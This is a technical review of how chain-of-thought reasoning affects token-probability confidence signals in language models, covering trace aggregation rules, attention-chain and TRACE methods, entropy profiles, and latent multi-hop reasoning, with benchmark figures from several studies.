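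In a larger experiment on free-form questions and summaries, Cheng and colleagues combined eight methods for detecting errors with four models, four datasets, three styles of chain-of-thought prompt and two ways of marking answers. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations, or 57%. Methods that compare several sampled answers were affected less than most.

When the researchers marked answers by matching text, AUROC for perplexity, a score computed from the average log-probability of the tokens, fell in 41 of 48 cases, but it fell in only 23 of 48 when they marked answers by meaning. The datasets included PopQA and TriviaQA, so this is weak evidence that a trace obscures errors in recalled facts.

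The chain of thought also changes which answers are wrong. If reasoning corrects the mistakes the model was unsure about, the remaining errors will be the confident ones. AUROC could then fall even if the trace didn't change the model's confidence in any particular answer.

Training also causes overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared the base versions of six models with versions trained to follow instructions. This training raised calibration error by 13.1 percentage points on average, and the standard chat format added another 2.7. If a reasoning model is more overconfident than a base model, the difference could therefore come from training rather than from the trace.

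Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) address both problems in *The Cost of Reasoning*, a study of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They ran the same Qwen3-VL 8B model with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, and tested a version trained to reason. For one dataset, the model had to name the breed of a cat or dog, a task on which reasoning helps little.

Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio. It tracks how quickly the error rate falls as a system discards its least confident answers, and compares this with a perfect ranking. A perfect signal scores 1, a random one scores 0, and a negative score is worse than random. For the average entropy of the answer tokens, the results were:

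| Dataset | Share correct: no trace / prompted trace / reasoning model | Rejection ratio: no trace / prompted trace / reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 79% / 76% / 77% | 0.74 / 0.21 / 0.09 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 56% / 52% / 56% | 0.51 / 0.17 / 0.07 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert questions) | 38% / 46% / 57% | 0.48 / 0.38 / 0.40 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 64% / 70% / 80% | 0.41 / 0.17 / −0.06 |

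The largest drop was on pet breeds, where accuracy did not improve, so it is hard to explain the drop as reasoning having removed the easily detected errors. The result also suggests that the loss of information comes from writing a trace and doesn't require a multi-step task. The drop was much smaller on MMMU-Pro-Vision.

Welch and colleagues attribute this certainty to "implicit answer conditioning", in which the trace reaches a conclusion that makes the answer tokens easy to predict. In one example, the model misreads a length of 2 inches as 3, and its confidence in "3" rises sharply as the trace approaches that conclusion. Across the test questions, confidence computed from the answer tokens tended to rise with a chain of thought, even on questions that the model got wrong both with and without one. Longer traces were associated with lower confidence, so length alone doesn't explain the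 increase.

To test the explanation, they took 3,900 OK-VQA responses in which the trace mentioned the final answer. They masked every such mention, left the final answer unchanged, and recomputed its probability. The rejection ratio of that probability rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 that the model achieved without a trace. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Since the answers were identical, the improvement cannot be due to changes in which questions the model got wrong.

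Much of the false certainty on this dataset therefore comes from repeating words already in the trace. The results are less clear for mathematics. On MathVista, masking random tokens substantially reduced the ranking quality, perhaps because it removed numbers needed for the calculation.

### When a higher answer probability points to an error

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, reports a stronger effect than a loss of information. The study used Qwen3 models, which have a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi fitted a formula to predict correctness on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from six confidence signals, including the log-probability of the answer tokens.

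For Qwen3 8B, the formula gave this signal a weight of +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. A higher answer probability therefore counted in favor of an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the weight was negative in both modes, at −0.080 with reasoning off and −0.379 with reasoning on. Althoubi claims a reversal only for the smaller model.

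The proposed explanation is that the trace commits the model to an answer, and the answer probability mainly measures how strong that commitment is. If so, a very high probability on a problem the model gets wrong means that the trace has strongly committed it to the wrong answer.

But a signal's weight in a formula with six inputs does not show how it performs by itself. The formula also included agreement between repeated answers, which received the largest weight for Qwen3 8B in both modes. When inputs overlap, one can get a small negative weight because it corrects for another. A closely related signal, answer-token entropy, did not reverse when Althoubi tested it separately on the same problems. Its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.62 for both models, with reasoning on and off.

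The data behind the negative weight are also limited. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B got about 96% of its answers right, and it made two or more errors in eight attempts on only 25 of the 500 problems. The weights come from a single fit without confidence intervals. With reasoning off, the 8B model still wrote about 1,200 tokens per problem, compared with about 5,250 with reasoning on, so the comparison was not between a trace and no trace.

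Some results from Welch and colleagues show a slight reversal for a signal used alone, such as −0.06 on MathVista. That value is so close to zero that it is safer to interpret it as a loss of information, so inverting the signal would be a poor remedy.

### Approximating the sum over traces

Sampling several traces and counting the answers directly estimates the overall probability of each answer. In the example with 42 and 36, about six in ten traces would end in 42. The model must write a new trace each time, and Li and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation and starts from a single response.

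Their method looks for the few tokens in the trace that matter most to the answer. It uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from the answer tokens and select up to three earlier tokens with the highest combined attention weights. Repeat from those tokens, and continue backward until the search finds no new tokens in the trace. The selected tokens form the "attention chain".
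2. Keep at most ten of them, choosing those for which the model's internal output is most similar to its output at the answer tokens.
3. Look for alternatives to each remaining token that had a probability above 0.01, and substitute them one at a time while leaving the others unchanged. Together with the original, this gives about seven versions on average.
4. For each version, compute the joint probability of the selected tokens and the answer, and add up the results.

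In symbols, the sum over all traces becomes

p̃(a | q) = Σ p(a, s | q), summed over the versions s

The approximation works if the important choice is among the selected tokens. Suppose the two readings of the word problem diverge at one word with probability 0.6. If that word is selected and the other selected tokens are nearly certain, the original version contributes about 0.6 × 0.99 = 0.59, which is the correct overall probability. If the word is not selected, the score can stay close to 0.99.

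Misses are likely, partly because the selected tokens are often not the points where the trace could have gone another way. Li and colleagues note that models typically give these tokens probabilities above 0.99. Changing one token also does not recreate a different trace. If the software substitutes the word that leads to 36 but keeps the later lines, those lines still lead to 42. The added term may then raise the score for 42 when it should have contributed almost nothing.

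The results below are averages over the nine models, with agreement measured over five sampled answers:

| Method | GSM8K: AUROC | GSM8K: calibration error | MATH: AUROC | MATH: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over answer tokens | 0.609 | 0.494 | 0.742 | 0.481 |
| Attention chain | 0.613 | 0.336 | 0.695 | 0.258 |
| Agreement | 0.664 | 0.289 | 0.795 | 0.158 |

The attention chain reduces calibration error considerably, but it barely changes AUROC on GSM8K and lowers it on MATH. On test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a constant score of 0.5 would have no calibration error. Any method that moves scores from near 1 toward 0.5 will therefore look better calibrated, even if it is no better at identifying errors. A simpler version that skips the substitutions and uses only the joint probability of the original tokens had even lower calibration error on both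 datasets (0.280 and 0.216), with slightly lower AUROCs.

The attention chain compared more favorably on BBH. Its AUROC was 0.667, compared with 0.650 for the answer tokens, and its calibration error was 0.242, compared with 0.316 for agreement. The method also needs only a few extra passes, which can run in parallel, whereas agreement requires several complete responses. But it needs access to attention weights, which restricts it to open models.

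## Scoring the whole trace: averages, weak spots and shape

The answer tokens mostly repeat a result the model has already written in its trace, so the trace is a more promising place to look for uncertainty. A confidence signal has to reduce the trace's hundreds or thousands of token probabilities to one number. The formula for doing this, called the aggregation rule, largely determines whether a single doubtful step affects the score.

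### One number from many tokens

Suppose a trace has 100 tokens. The model gives 99 of them a probability of 0.99. At the remaining one it writes the wrong result of a multiplication, with a probability of 0.3. Five common rules give these scores:

- Arithmetic mean: (99 × 0.99 + 0.3) / 100 = 0.983
- Geometric mean: (0.99⁹⁹ × 0.3)^(1/100) = 0.978
- Product: 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.3 = 0.11
- Worst window of ten consecutive tokens: (9 × 0.99 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.921
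- Minimum: 0.3

Here is the same trace next to three others that have no such step:

| Trace | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Product | Worst ten-token window | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 tokens at 0.99, one at 0.3 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.11 | 0.921 | 0.3 |
| 100 tokens at 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.37 | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| 219 tokens at 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.11 | 0.990 | 0.99 |
| 100 tokens at 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.11 | 0.978 | 0.978 |

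The wrong step lowers the two means by only about 0.01. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, it would lower the arithmetic mean from 0.990 to 0.989. The product falls a lot, but no further than it would for a faultless trace of 219 tokens. The geometric mean corrects for length, but it can't distinguish slight uncertainty at every token from serious uncertainty at one. Only the window and the minimum single out the wrong step, and both ignore most of the trace. The same rules work for entropy, with the maximum in place of the minimum.

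Averages over the whole trace still contain some information. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of competition mathematics problems. The arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and a score computed from average entropy had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.74, averaged over all models and problem sets. The attention-chain study, which used smaller models and easier problems, found an AUROC of only 0.61 for the whole-response average on GSM8K.

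The three scores had average calibration errors of 0.33 to 0.42, but these figures may not reflect calibration on the full problem sets. For Qwen2.5 7B, the error of the arithmetic mean was about 0.45 on all four sets, although the model solved 76% of the problems in the easiest set and 9% in the hardest. This is probably because the researchers drew subsamples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as the attention-chain study did. In such a subsample, an average confidence of 0.95 produces an error of 0.45 whatever the model's accuracy on the full problem set.

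### Wording choices and forking tokens

A low token probability may reflect only a choice of wording. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.5 to "the" and 0.5 to "a". The entropy is 1 bit, the same as for an even split between two results of a multiplication, but the choice between "the" and "a" doesn't affect the answer.

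Forking tokens, where a text could have gone another way, also differ in how much they affect the answer. In the word problem with two readings, the fork decided whether the answer was 42 or 36. But a model multiplying 12 by 8 may be split between doing it in one step and adding 10 × 8 to 2 × 8, and both routes give 96. A word such as "wait" can also be a fork, after which a model may recheck a step that was already correct.

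Words like "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" are common in long traces. In *Uncertainty Under the Curve*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that these three words made up about one token in 100 across 100,000 mathematics examples from a DeepSeek reasoning model. At that rate, a trace of 5,000 tokens would have about 50 of them. If even a few tokens in every long trace have low probabilities for harmless reasons, the minimum token probability will be low whether the answer is right or wrong.

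Grünefeld and colleagues gave the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 a dice problem that produced both harmless and meaningful peaks in uncertainty. The model had to say how much more likely an event with a probability of 50% was than one with a probability of 25%. The expected answer was the difference, 25%, but in one version of the problem the model used the ratio and answered 200%. Its uncertainty rose to about 2.4 times the surrounding average at the sentence where it settled on the ratio. However, the largest peaks came at the very beginning and at the "Final Answer" heading, where the calculation was not at stake. The same was true in the correct trace for the other version.

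### Weighting the keywords

One remedy is to leave out most of the trace. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, let the model itself choose the words that count:

1. The model solves the problem in numbered steps.
2. It extracts keywords from each step, such as a name or a number.
3. It rates the importance of each keyword to the final answer from 1 to 10.
4. The software averages the probabilities of the keywords, weighted by their ratings.

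With pᵢ for the probability of keyword i and tᵢ for its rating, the confidence is

c = Σ tᵢpᵢ / Σ tᵢ

If the wrong step in the 100-token trace is one of five equally important keywords, and the other four have probabilities of 0.99, the score is 0.85 instead of 0.983.

Zhang and Zhang give an example in which a model has to say which of two bands has more members. It names the wrong band, assigning every token of the name a probability of 1.0. But in the trace, the model gave the two membership figures probabilities of only 0.1 and 0.05, and the weighted average lowers its confidence in the answer to 30%.

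The measured improvements are less dramatic. For Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the average over the answer tokens with the keyword average raised AUROC from 0.54 to 0.62 on HotpotQA, whose questions link two facts, and from 0.53 to 0.64 on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic. On three other datasets, it rose by 0.06 to 0.08. Llama 2 13B gained about as much or more on questions that link facts, but less on arithmetic.

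The baseline used only the answer, so these gains are better evidence for including the trace than for selecting keywords from it. Weighting the keywords by importance did improve on an unweighted average of the same keywords. But the model chooses and rates the keywords from its own reasoning, so it may leave out the step that went wrong.

### Worst windows and local spikes

Fu, Wang and colleagues developed *Deep Think with Confidence*, a method that looks for weak stretches of a trace instead of weak words. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, describe and test it. At each position i, it computes a score from the k most probable next tokens, where Pᵢ(j) is the probability of the j-th:

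cᵢ = − (1/k) × Σ log Pᵢ(j)

The score is high when one candidate dominates, because the other candidates then have very low probabilities, which have large negative logarithms. With four candidates and natural logarithms, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.46, and an even split gives 1.39. Liu and colleagues used 20 candidates.

One version of the method averages this score over the last 2,048 tokens of the trace. Another averages it within groups of consecutive tokens (1,024 per group in this test) and scores the trace by its least confident tenth of groups. With groups this long, only sustained uncertainty lowers the score much. A single wording choice has almost no effect, but the drawback is that neither does a single slip like the one in the 100-token example.

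The method uses these scores to discard the least confident of many traces for the same question, then takes a vote among the rest, giving confident traces more weight. Liu and colleagues sampled 128 traces per question from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. On 300 GSM8K questions, an ordinary majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Using the worst-group score to discard a tenth of the traces raised this to 93.7%, a difference of one question. Keeping only the highest-scoring tenth lowered it to 92.0%. Doing the same on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 73.3%.

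Liu and colleagues attribute the losses to their smaller number of traces. The original tests used 512 traces per question, so keeping the best tenth still left about 51 votes instead of 13. Filtering is also a demanding test for any signal because all the competing traces answer the same question, so detecting which questions are hard doesn't help.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, score a single response and look for shorter spikes. Their formula adds up three kinds of risk with fixed weights:

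risk = α × D + β × M + γ × L

D is an average of token entropy that gives later tokens less weight. M is the highest average entropy in any short window. L is the sum of every token's surprisal (the negative logarithm of its probability), divided by a power of the response's length. The confidence is exp(−risk). A second version, TRACE+, fits a logistic regression to a larger set of features, including response length, using answers already marked right or wrong.

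Among responses with similar average risk, those with higher spikes were wrong more often, so averaging loses useful information. The following AUROCs for Qwen2.5 7B indicate how much of this information each rule recovers. SVAMP contains word problems, and the other two datasets contain factual questions.

| Rule | SVAMP | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of first token | 0.721 | 0.806 | 0.590 |
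| Mean token probability | 0.782 | 0.774 | 0.615 |
| Product of token probabilities | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.619 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.585 |
| Mean entropy | 0.816 | 0.796 | 0.626 |
| Highest entropy | 0.763 | 0.820 | 0.613 |
| Entropy in windows | 0.817 | 0.822 | 0.625 |
| TRACE | 0.825 | 0.835 | 0.641 |
| TRACE+ | 0.864 | 0.847 | 0.654 |

On the word problems, the single worst token was a poorer guide than the average, whether measured by probability or entropy. Windows did better than single tokens but no better than mean entropy, and the full TRACE formula added only 0.009. On TriviaQA, the highest token entropy beat the mean. This fits the pattern in short factual answers, where most of the uncertainty is at one token.

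Xu and colleagues also removed groups of features from TRACE+ one at a time. Its average AUROC over four datasets fell from 0.792 to 0.786 without the local entropy features and did not change without the local surprisal features, so the spikes seem to add little to its other features. Without response length, it fell to 0.757. When short, medium and long answers were scored separately, TRACE+ still had the highest AUROC in each group, so it measures more than length. It detected some kinds of mistake better than others, with an AUROC of 0.927 for wrong numbers, 0.836 for wrong names and similar short spans, and 0.607 for false claims.

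### Counting the tokens where two models disagree

Comparing two models offers another way to filter out wording choices. Li and colleagues ran a second, smaller model over the finished trace. At each position, they compared the two models' probability distributions for the next token, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) / 2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

Here H is the entropy. The divergence is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no token in common. When both models are split evenly between "the" and "a", each has an entropy of 1 bit, but the divergence is 0. If one model gives 0.9 to "96" and 0.1 to "98", and the other does the reverse, the divergence is 0.53 bits. A token counts as divergent if its divergence exceeds a threshold. The researchers used 100 training problems to set this threshold at 0.50 for Qwen2.5, 0.60 for Qwen3 and 0.85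 for Gemma 3.

The simpler of their two scores depends only on the number of divergent tokens, m. It is 0.95 with no divergent tokens, falls by 0.09 for each one, and stays at 0.05 for ten or more. The other score raises the trace's mean token probability to the power m + 4. With a mean of 0.95, this gives 0.81 for no divergent tokens and 0.49 for ten.

The idea of counting came from an experiment on the attention chain, which multiplies the probabilities of a few selected tokens. Calibration generally improved when Li and colleagues replaced each of those probabilities with the trace's mean token probability, and even when they used the same constant for every trace. Much of the attention chain's better calibration therefore seems to come from the number of factors in the product. For example, ten factors of 0.95 multiply to 0.60, which is closer than 0.95 is to the accuracy of a test set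 where half the answers are right.

The same caution applies to the new scores' calibration errors, which averaged 0.130 for the count alone and 0.132 for the combined score. AUROC, a better guide here, averaged 0.753 for the count and 0.808 for the combination, about 0.07 above the best whole-trace average. Part of this gain may come from length, since a longer trace has more places where two models can disagree. Two models with different writing styles may also disagree about wording, although choosing both from the same family should reduce this.

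The two models can score a trace written by a third. Two small Qwen2.5 models scored traces from the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 on four sets of competition problems, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.79 for the count and 0.75 to 0.82 for the combined score. The method can therefore be used without the original model's token probabilities, but it still needs the raw trace and was tested only on mathematics.

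### Arithmetic, facts and popular misconceptions

In a separate study, *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) applied the same entropy measures to arithmetic and factual questions and found a large contrast between the two. Qwen3 14B solved 84.4% of 500 GSM8K problems. Mean entropy over the response separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.706, and the AUROC for the highest entropy at any token was 0.724. Mean entropy was 49% higher in wrong responses than in right ones. Discarding the half of the responses with the most entropy raised accuracy on the rest to 93.2%. Response length was a stronger predictor, with an AUROC of 0.849, and adding entropy raised that by only 0.002.

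On 790 questions from TruthfulQA, the AUROC of entropy was 0.520. The average entropies of right and wrong answers differed by 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 on GSM8K. When Liu divided the questions into 24 subject categories, the AUROC was 0.658 in half of them and 0.395 in the other half, where wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones. Liu argues that the two effects cancel out in the overall figure. But many categories contain few questions, and the 95% confidence interval for the second half extends to 0.502, so the evidence for a reversal is weak.

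TruthfulQA can't support Liu's general claim that models are confidently wrong about facts but uncertain when they make arithmetic errors. One of its questions is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. They pass harmlessly through the body, but training text also contains folklore that says otherwise. A test made up of such questions should elicit an unusually large share of the confident false beliefs that token probabilities can't reveal.

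Other factual datasets give quite different results. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.796 on TriviaQA, only slightly below the 0.816 on word problems and far above the 0.626 on TruthfulQA. Liu also tested FreshQA, a set of factual questions whose answers may change over time, and gives AUROCs of 0.657 and 0.767 in different parts of the paper, the higher of which exceeds the result on GSM8K. Low scores on TruthfulQA therefore reflect popular misconceptions more than factual recall.

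Grading is also less reliable for TruthfulQA's free-form answers than for the numbers in GSM8K. When Liu graded the free-form answers by word overlap, 25.9% counted as correct and entropy had an AUROC of 0.571. When a 3-billion-parameter language model graded them, 54.6% counted as correct and the AUROC was 0.599. That model agreed with the benchmark's reference answers only 77% of the time. Random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5, so they may explain some of the contrast with arithmetic.

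AUROC also varied by model. In another comparison on the same questions, it was 0.622 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.537 for Qwen3 4B and 0.490 for Qwen3 14B. Liu suggests that larger models have a weaker entropy signal, but three models from two families are little evidence for a trend.

For questions that link two facts, Liu reports an AUROC of 0.485 on 100 questions from HotpotQA. This measures how well entropy predicts whether the model would benefit from reading relevant documents before answering, not how well it detects wrong answers. With documents, the average score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 0.123 to 0.783, so most questions probably benefited, leaving few for comparison. The keyword results from Zhang and Zhang, which reached 0.62 to 0.67 on HotpotQA, are more relevant here because they concern correctness.

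In Liu's HotpotQA test, the model appeared more confident than on TruthfulQA (mean entropy of 0.147 against 0.188), although it did very badly without documents. A threshold chosen on one dataset could therefore accept far too many wrong answers on another.

### How uncertainty changes over a trace

Averages give the same score to a trace that begins with uncertainty and resolves it as to one that begins confidently and ends in uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues tried to keep this difference by treating the trace as a series of measurements over time. They measured three quantities at each token:

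- the entropy of the next-token distribution
- p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token, which is largest when p is 0.5
- how strongly that probability would respond to small changes in the model's parameters, which they interpret as a sign of how well the training data support the token

They then measured the same quantities for the model's eventual answer at each point in the trace, which gave six series. For each series, they calculated the mean of the first quarter, the middle half and the last quarter, the slope of a straight line fitted to all the values, and r², which measures how closely the line fits. For each model and dataset, they trained a separate logistic regression on marked answers to combine the 30 features.

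| Model | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.519 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.657 |

On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems that use improbable words, the results are close to chance for two of the smallest models, although both did well on GSM8K. This may be because a true-or-false answer can be right by luck. If a model is only guessing, half of its poor traces will still end in the right answer, and nothing in the trace can identify them. Grünefeld and colleagues also note that GSM8K is old enough for models to have seen it in training.

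Liu and colleagues found something similar on ReClor, a set of difficult multiple-choice logic questions. They trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict correctness from the sequence of token scores, without the text. It was only modestly better than guessing with traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but did much better with traces from a 7-billion-parameter model.

On GSM8K, the profiles outperformed self-certainty for four of the five models and matched it for Qwen3. Self-certainty, the average distance of each next-token distribution from an even spread, had AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.73. This comparison doesn't establish that shape matters, because the profiles also include averages and were trained on marked answers, while self-certainty needs no training. The slope and r² in the profiles gained weight relative to the means as the traces grew longer, which is more direct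 evidence for shape.

The typical shape of a correct trace is less clear. In their abstract, Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the steeper decline in uncertainty to correct traces, but in their discussion they attribute it to incorrect ones. Their detailed analysis mostly supports the abstract, since uncertainty generally fell less over incorrect traces. Uncertainty followed a straight line more closely over correct traces in Llama 3.1, but over incorrect traces in the reasoning models.

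Xu and colleagues also tested the slope of entropy as an untrained rule. Its AUROC was 0.351 on SVAMP and 0.235 on TriviaQA, so it tended to score wrong answers higher than right ones. Reversing the sign would give 0.649 and 0.765. A trained classifier can learn the right direction for each model and dataset, but a fixed rule uses one direction chosen in advance.

Slope may also partly measure the length of the trace. If entropy falls by 0.5 bits, the slope is −0.005 bits per token over 100 tokens but half as steep over 200. Wrong answers in arithmetic tend to follow longer traces, so they could have shallower slopes even if entropy fell by the same amount.

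### Early and late signals

Grünefeld and colleagues reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens of each trace, close to the best result for complete traces. They suggest that software could stop a failing attempt early and start another. But for models without long reasoning traces, 300 tokens may be most of a GSM8K solution, so the best result may not be a very early prediction.

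Liu and colleagues moved a 64-token window along each trace and trained NeuralConf on one position at a time. Windows closer to the end generally predicted correctness better on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. The last part of a trace also generally predicted correctness better than an opening part of the same length, so the amount of text doesn't explain the difference.

These findings are compatible because an early signal can be strong even if a later one is stronger. Grünefeld and colleagues report AUROCs that rose steadily as they included more of the trace. Both studies used GSM8K and the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, so the apparent conflict doesn't come from testing different systems.

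Early and late tokens probably reflect different things, though. Early tokens may show that the question is hard for the model before it has made any mistake. Near the end, the model has either settled on a result or is still changing course. In short answers without a long trace, early tokens can instead be more informative than late ones. On TriviaQA, Xu and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.806 for entropy at the first few tokens and 0.722 at the last few, while on SVAMP the two were almost equal, at 0.811 and 0.801.

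Another approach tracks the model's uncertainty about the answer instead of the next word, which avoids the problem of wording. Zhu and colleagues interrupted the trace at every token, added the opening of a final answer, measured the entropy of what the model would write next, and summed these entropies over the trace. On multiple-choice science questions where repeated attempts agreed, the model usually favored its final choice early and kept to it. Where the attempts disagreed, the leading option changed often.

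The total correlated with the spread of answers over 64 attempts, at 0.60 for a 14-billion-parameter model on the science questions and 0.82 on competition mathematics. But consistent answers aren't always correct. On four of the 60 science questions with the most consistent answers, the model was wrong every time. The procedure also requires the true answer, which a user wouldn't have, because it inserts all but that answer's last token. When Grünefeld and colleagues instead tracked the model's own eventual answer, the resulting series predicted correctness on GSM8K less well than the series for the next token, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.76 against 0.72 to 0.79.

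Grünefeld and colleagues generated only one trace per question, so their early signal could come entirely from question difficulty. The NeuralConf study allows a stricter test because it generated 128 traces per question, and traces for the same question share its difficulty. Weighting each trace's vote by its NeuralConf score raised accuracy over a plain majority vote from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. With 300 questions per dataset, each gain amounts to about two questions or fewer. The majority vote left little room for improvement on GSM8K and MATH, but the gain was just as small on MMLU, where there was more room.

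## Chains of facts and confidence in single steps

Questions that link two facts fall between recall and calculation. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can often answer "Austin" without writing "Texas", leaving no trace to examine. If it does write out the steps, it recalls each fact separately and may get any of them wrong, and a score for the whole trace doesn't identify the faulty step.

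### Linking facts the model doesn't write down

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, the model determined internally that Dallas is in Texas, then combined "Texas" with the idea of naming a capital to predict "Austin". The researchers tested such explanations by replacing parts of the internal computation. For the prompt "the opposite of small is", replacing the values for "antonym" with those for "synonym" changed the output from "large" to "little".

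Researchers call the unwritten link, here Texas, the bridge entity. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for bridge entities in three Llama 2 models, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They converted the activations at the end of the song title into token probabilities and measured the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". It was higher than when the prompt named another song, such as "Thriller", in about 70% of cases, against 50% expected by chance. When they strengthened this internal recall, the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" in 60% of cases.

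The two effects occurred together about 40% of the time, which is more than the 25% expected by chance but about what two unrelated effects of these sizes would produce (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). Results varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of types, the evidence for both hops was present in more than 80% of prompts. Larger models were better at the first hop but not at the second.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, offer an explanation of why the second hop fails. They took activations from questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" and inserted them into another prompt that made the model describe the entity the activations contained. In six open models, the intermediate entity (John Lennon in this example) appeared at the end of the first hop in 41% to 78% of cases, almost always in the early layers. The final answer appeared later, at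 the last token of the question.

Biran and colleagues studied only failures on questions for which the model knew both facts separately. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared at later layers in these failures than in successes, perhaps too late for the layers that could have recalled the second fact. To test this, they copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to finish the computation. In up to 66% of failures, some choice of layers led to the correct answer. This is an upper limit on what the method could repair, since finding the right layers required knowing the answer.

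*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the established term "compositionality gap" for such failures. They don't all come from weak recall. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt itself supplied three people's birth years and three statements about who shared a birth year with whom. No model, even with 8 billion parameters, reliably beat the 33% expected from guessing. The best reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of that advantage. The origin of the facts can matter too. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts internally, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

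For confidence estimation, the difficulty is that one answer probability has to reflect two facts and the link between them. In an idealized model that weighs up several bridge entities,

p(answer) = Σ p(bridge) × p(answer | bridge), summed over all bridge entities

If the model assigns Texas a probability of 0.9 and then, given Texas, assigns Austin 0.8, and no other state leads to Austin, the answer has a probability of 0.72. It would also be 0.72 if the model assigned 1 to Texas and 0.72 to Austin, so the answer's probability doesn't show which fact to check. A real network may not carry uncertainty about the state through to its answer. If its intermediate result is Oklahoma, it could answer "Oklahoma City" with a probability close to 1.

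The model may also answer without using the bridge entity. Some models complete "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", presumably because the names often occur together. For each model, Biran and colleagues removed between 8,000 and 12,000 such questions from their set of 82,020.

If the model instead writes "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin", its uncertainty about each fact appears at a different token. The probability of "Austin" is still informative about the second fact, unlike the probability of the final number in a word problem, which usually repeats an earlier line. But the probability of "Austin" no longer includes uncertainty about whether Dallas is in Texas.

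### The compounding-error model

The simplest way to combine step confidences is to multiply them. If two steps have chances of 0.9 and 0.8 of being right, this gives a 0.72 chance that both are right. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and twenty give about 0.36.

Multiplying separate chances assumes that the steps are independent. Without that assumption, the chance that both hops are right could be anything from 0.7, if their errors never coincide, to 0.8, if the first hop fails only when the second does. For the five steps, the range is 0.75 to 0.95, so the product is close to the bottom of that range. Errors are likely to coincide when they have a common cause, such as a misread question or a person the model has learned very little about. But the product can be too high when the model has to link the facts internally, because it may have learned both facts and still fail to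 combine them.

If each factor is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right, the product is exactly the chance that the whole chain is right. The chance that the answer is right may differ.

A model can correct itself, which makes the whole chain more likely to be right. If each of five steps had a 0.95 chance of being correct and the model repaired half of its errors before they affected anything else, each step would effectively have a chance of 0.975, and the chain would have a chance of 0.88. In *Diagnosing Multi-step Reasoning Failures in Black-box LLMs via Stepwise Confidence Attribution*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) told models that an answer was wrong and asked them to try again. Also pointing out the steps with low confidence raised the rate of successful corrections by up to 13.5%. Because the models were told about the error, the experiment doesn't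 measure how often they correct themselves unprompted.

A wrong step can also leave the answer right. If g is the chance of a right answer after at least one wrong step, then

P(answer right) = P(all steps right) + P(some step wrong) × g

For a yes-or-no question, g may be about 0.5, which raises the two-hop figure from 0.72 to 0.86. In arithmetic, a wrong intermediate number usually changes the result, so g should be much closer to 0.

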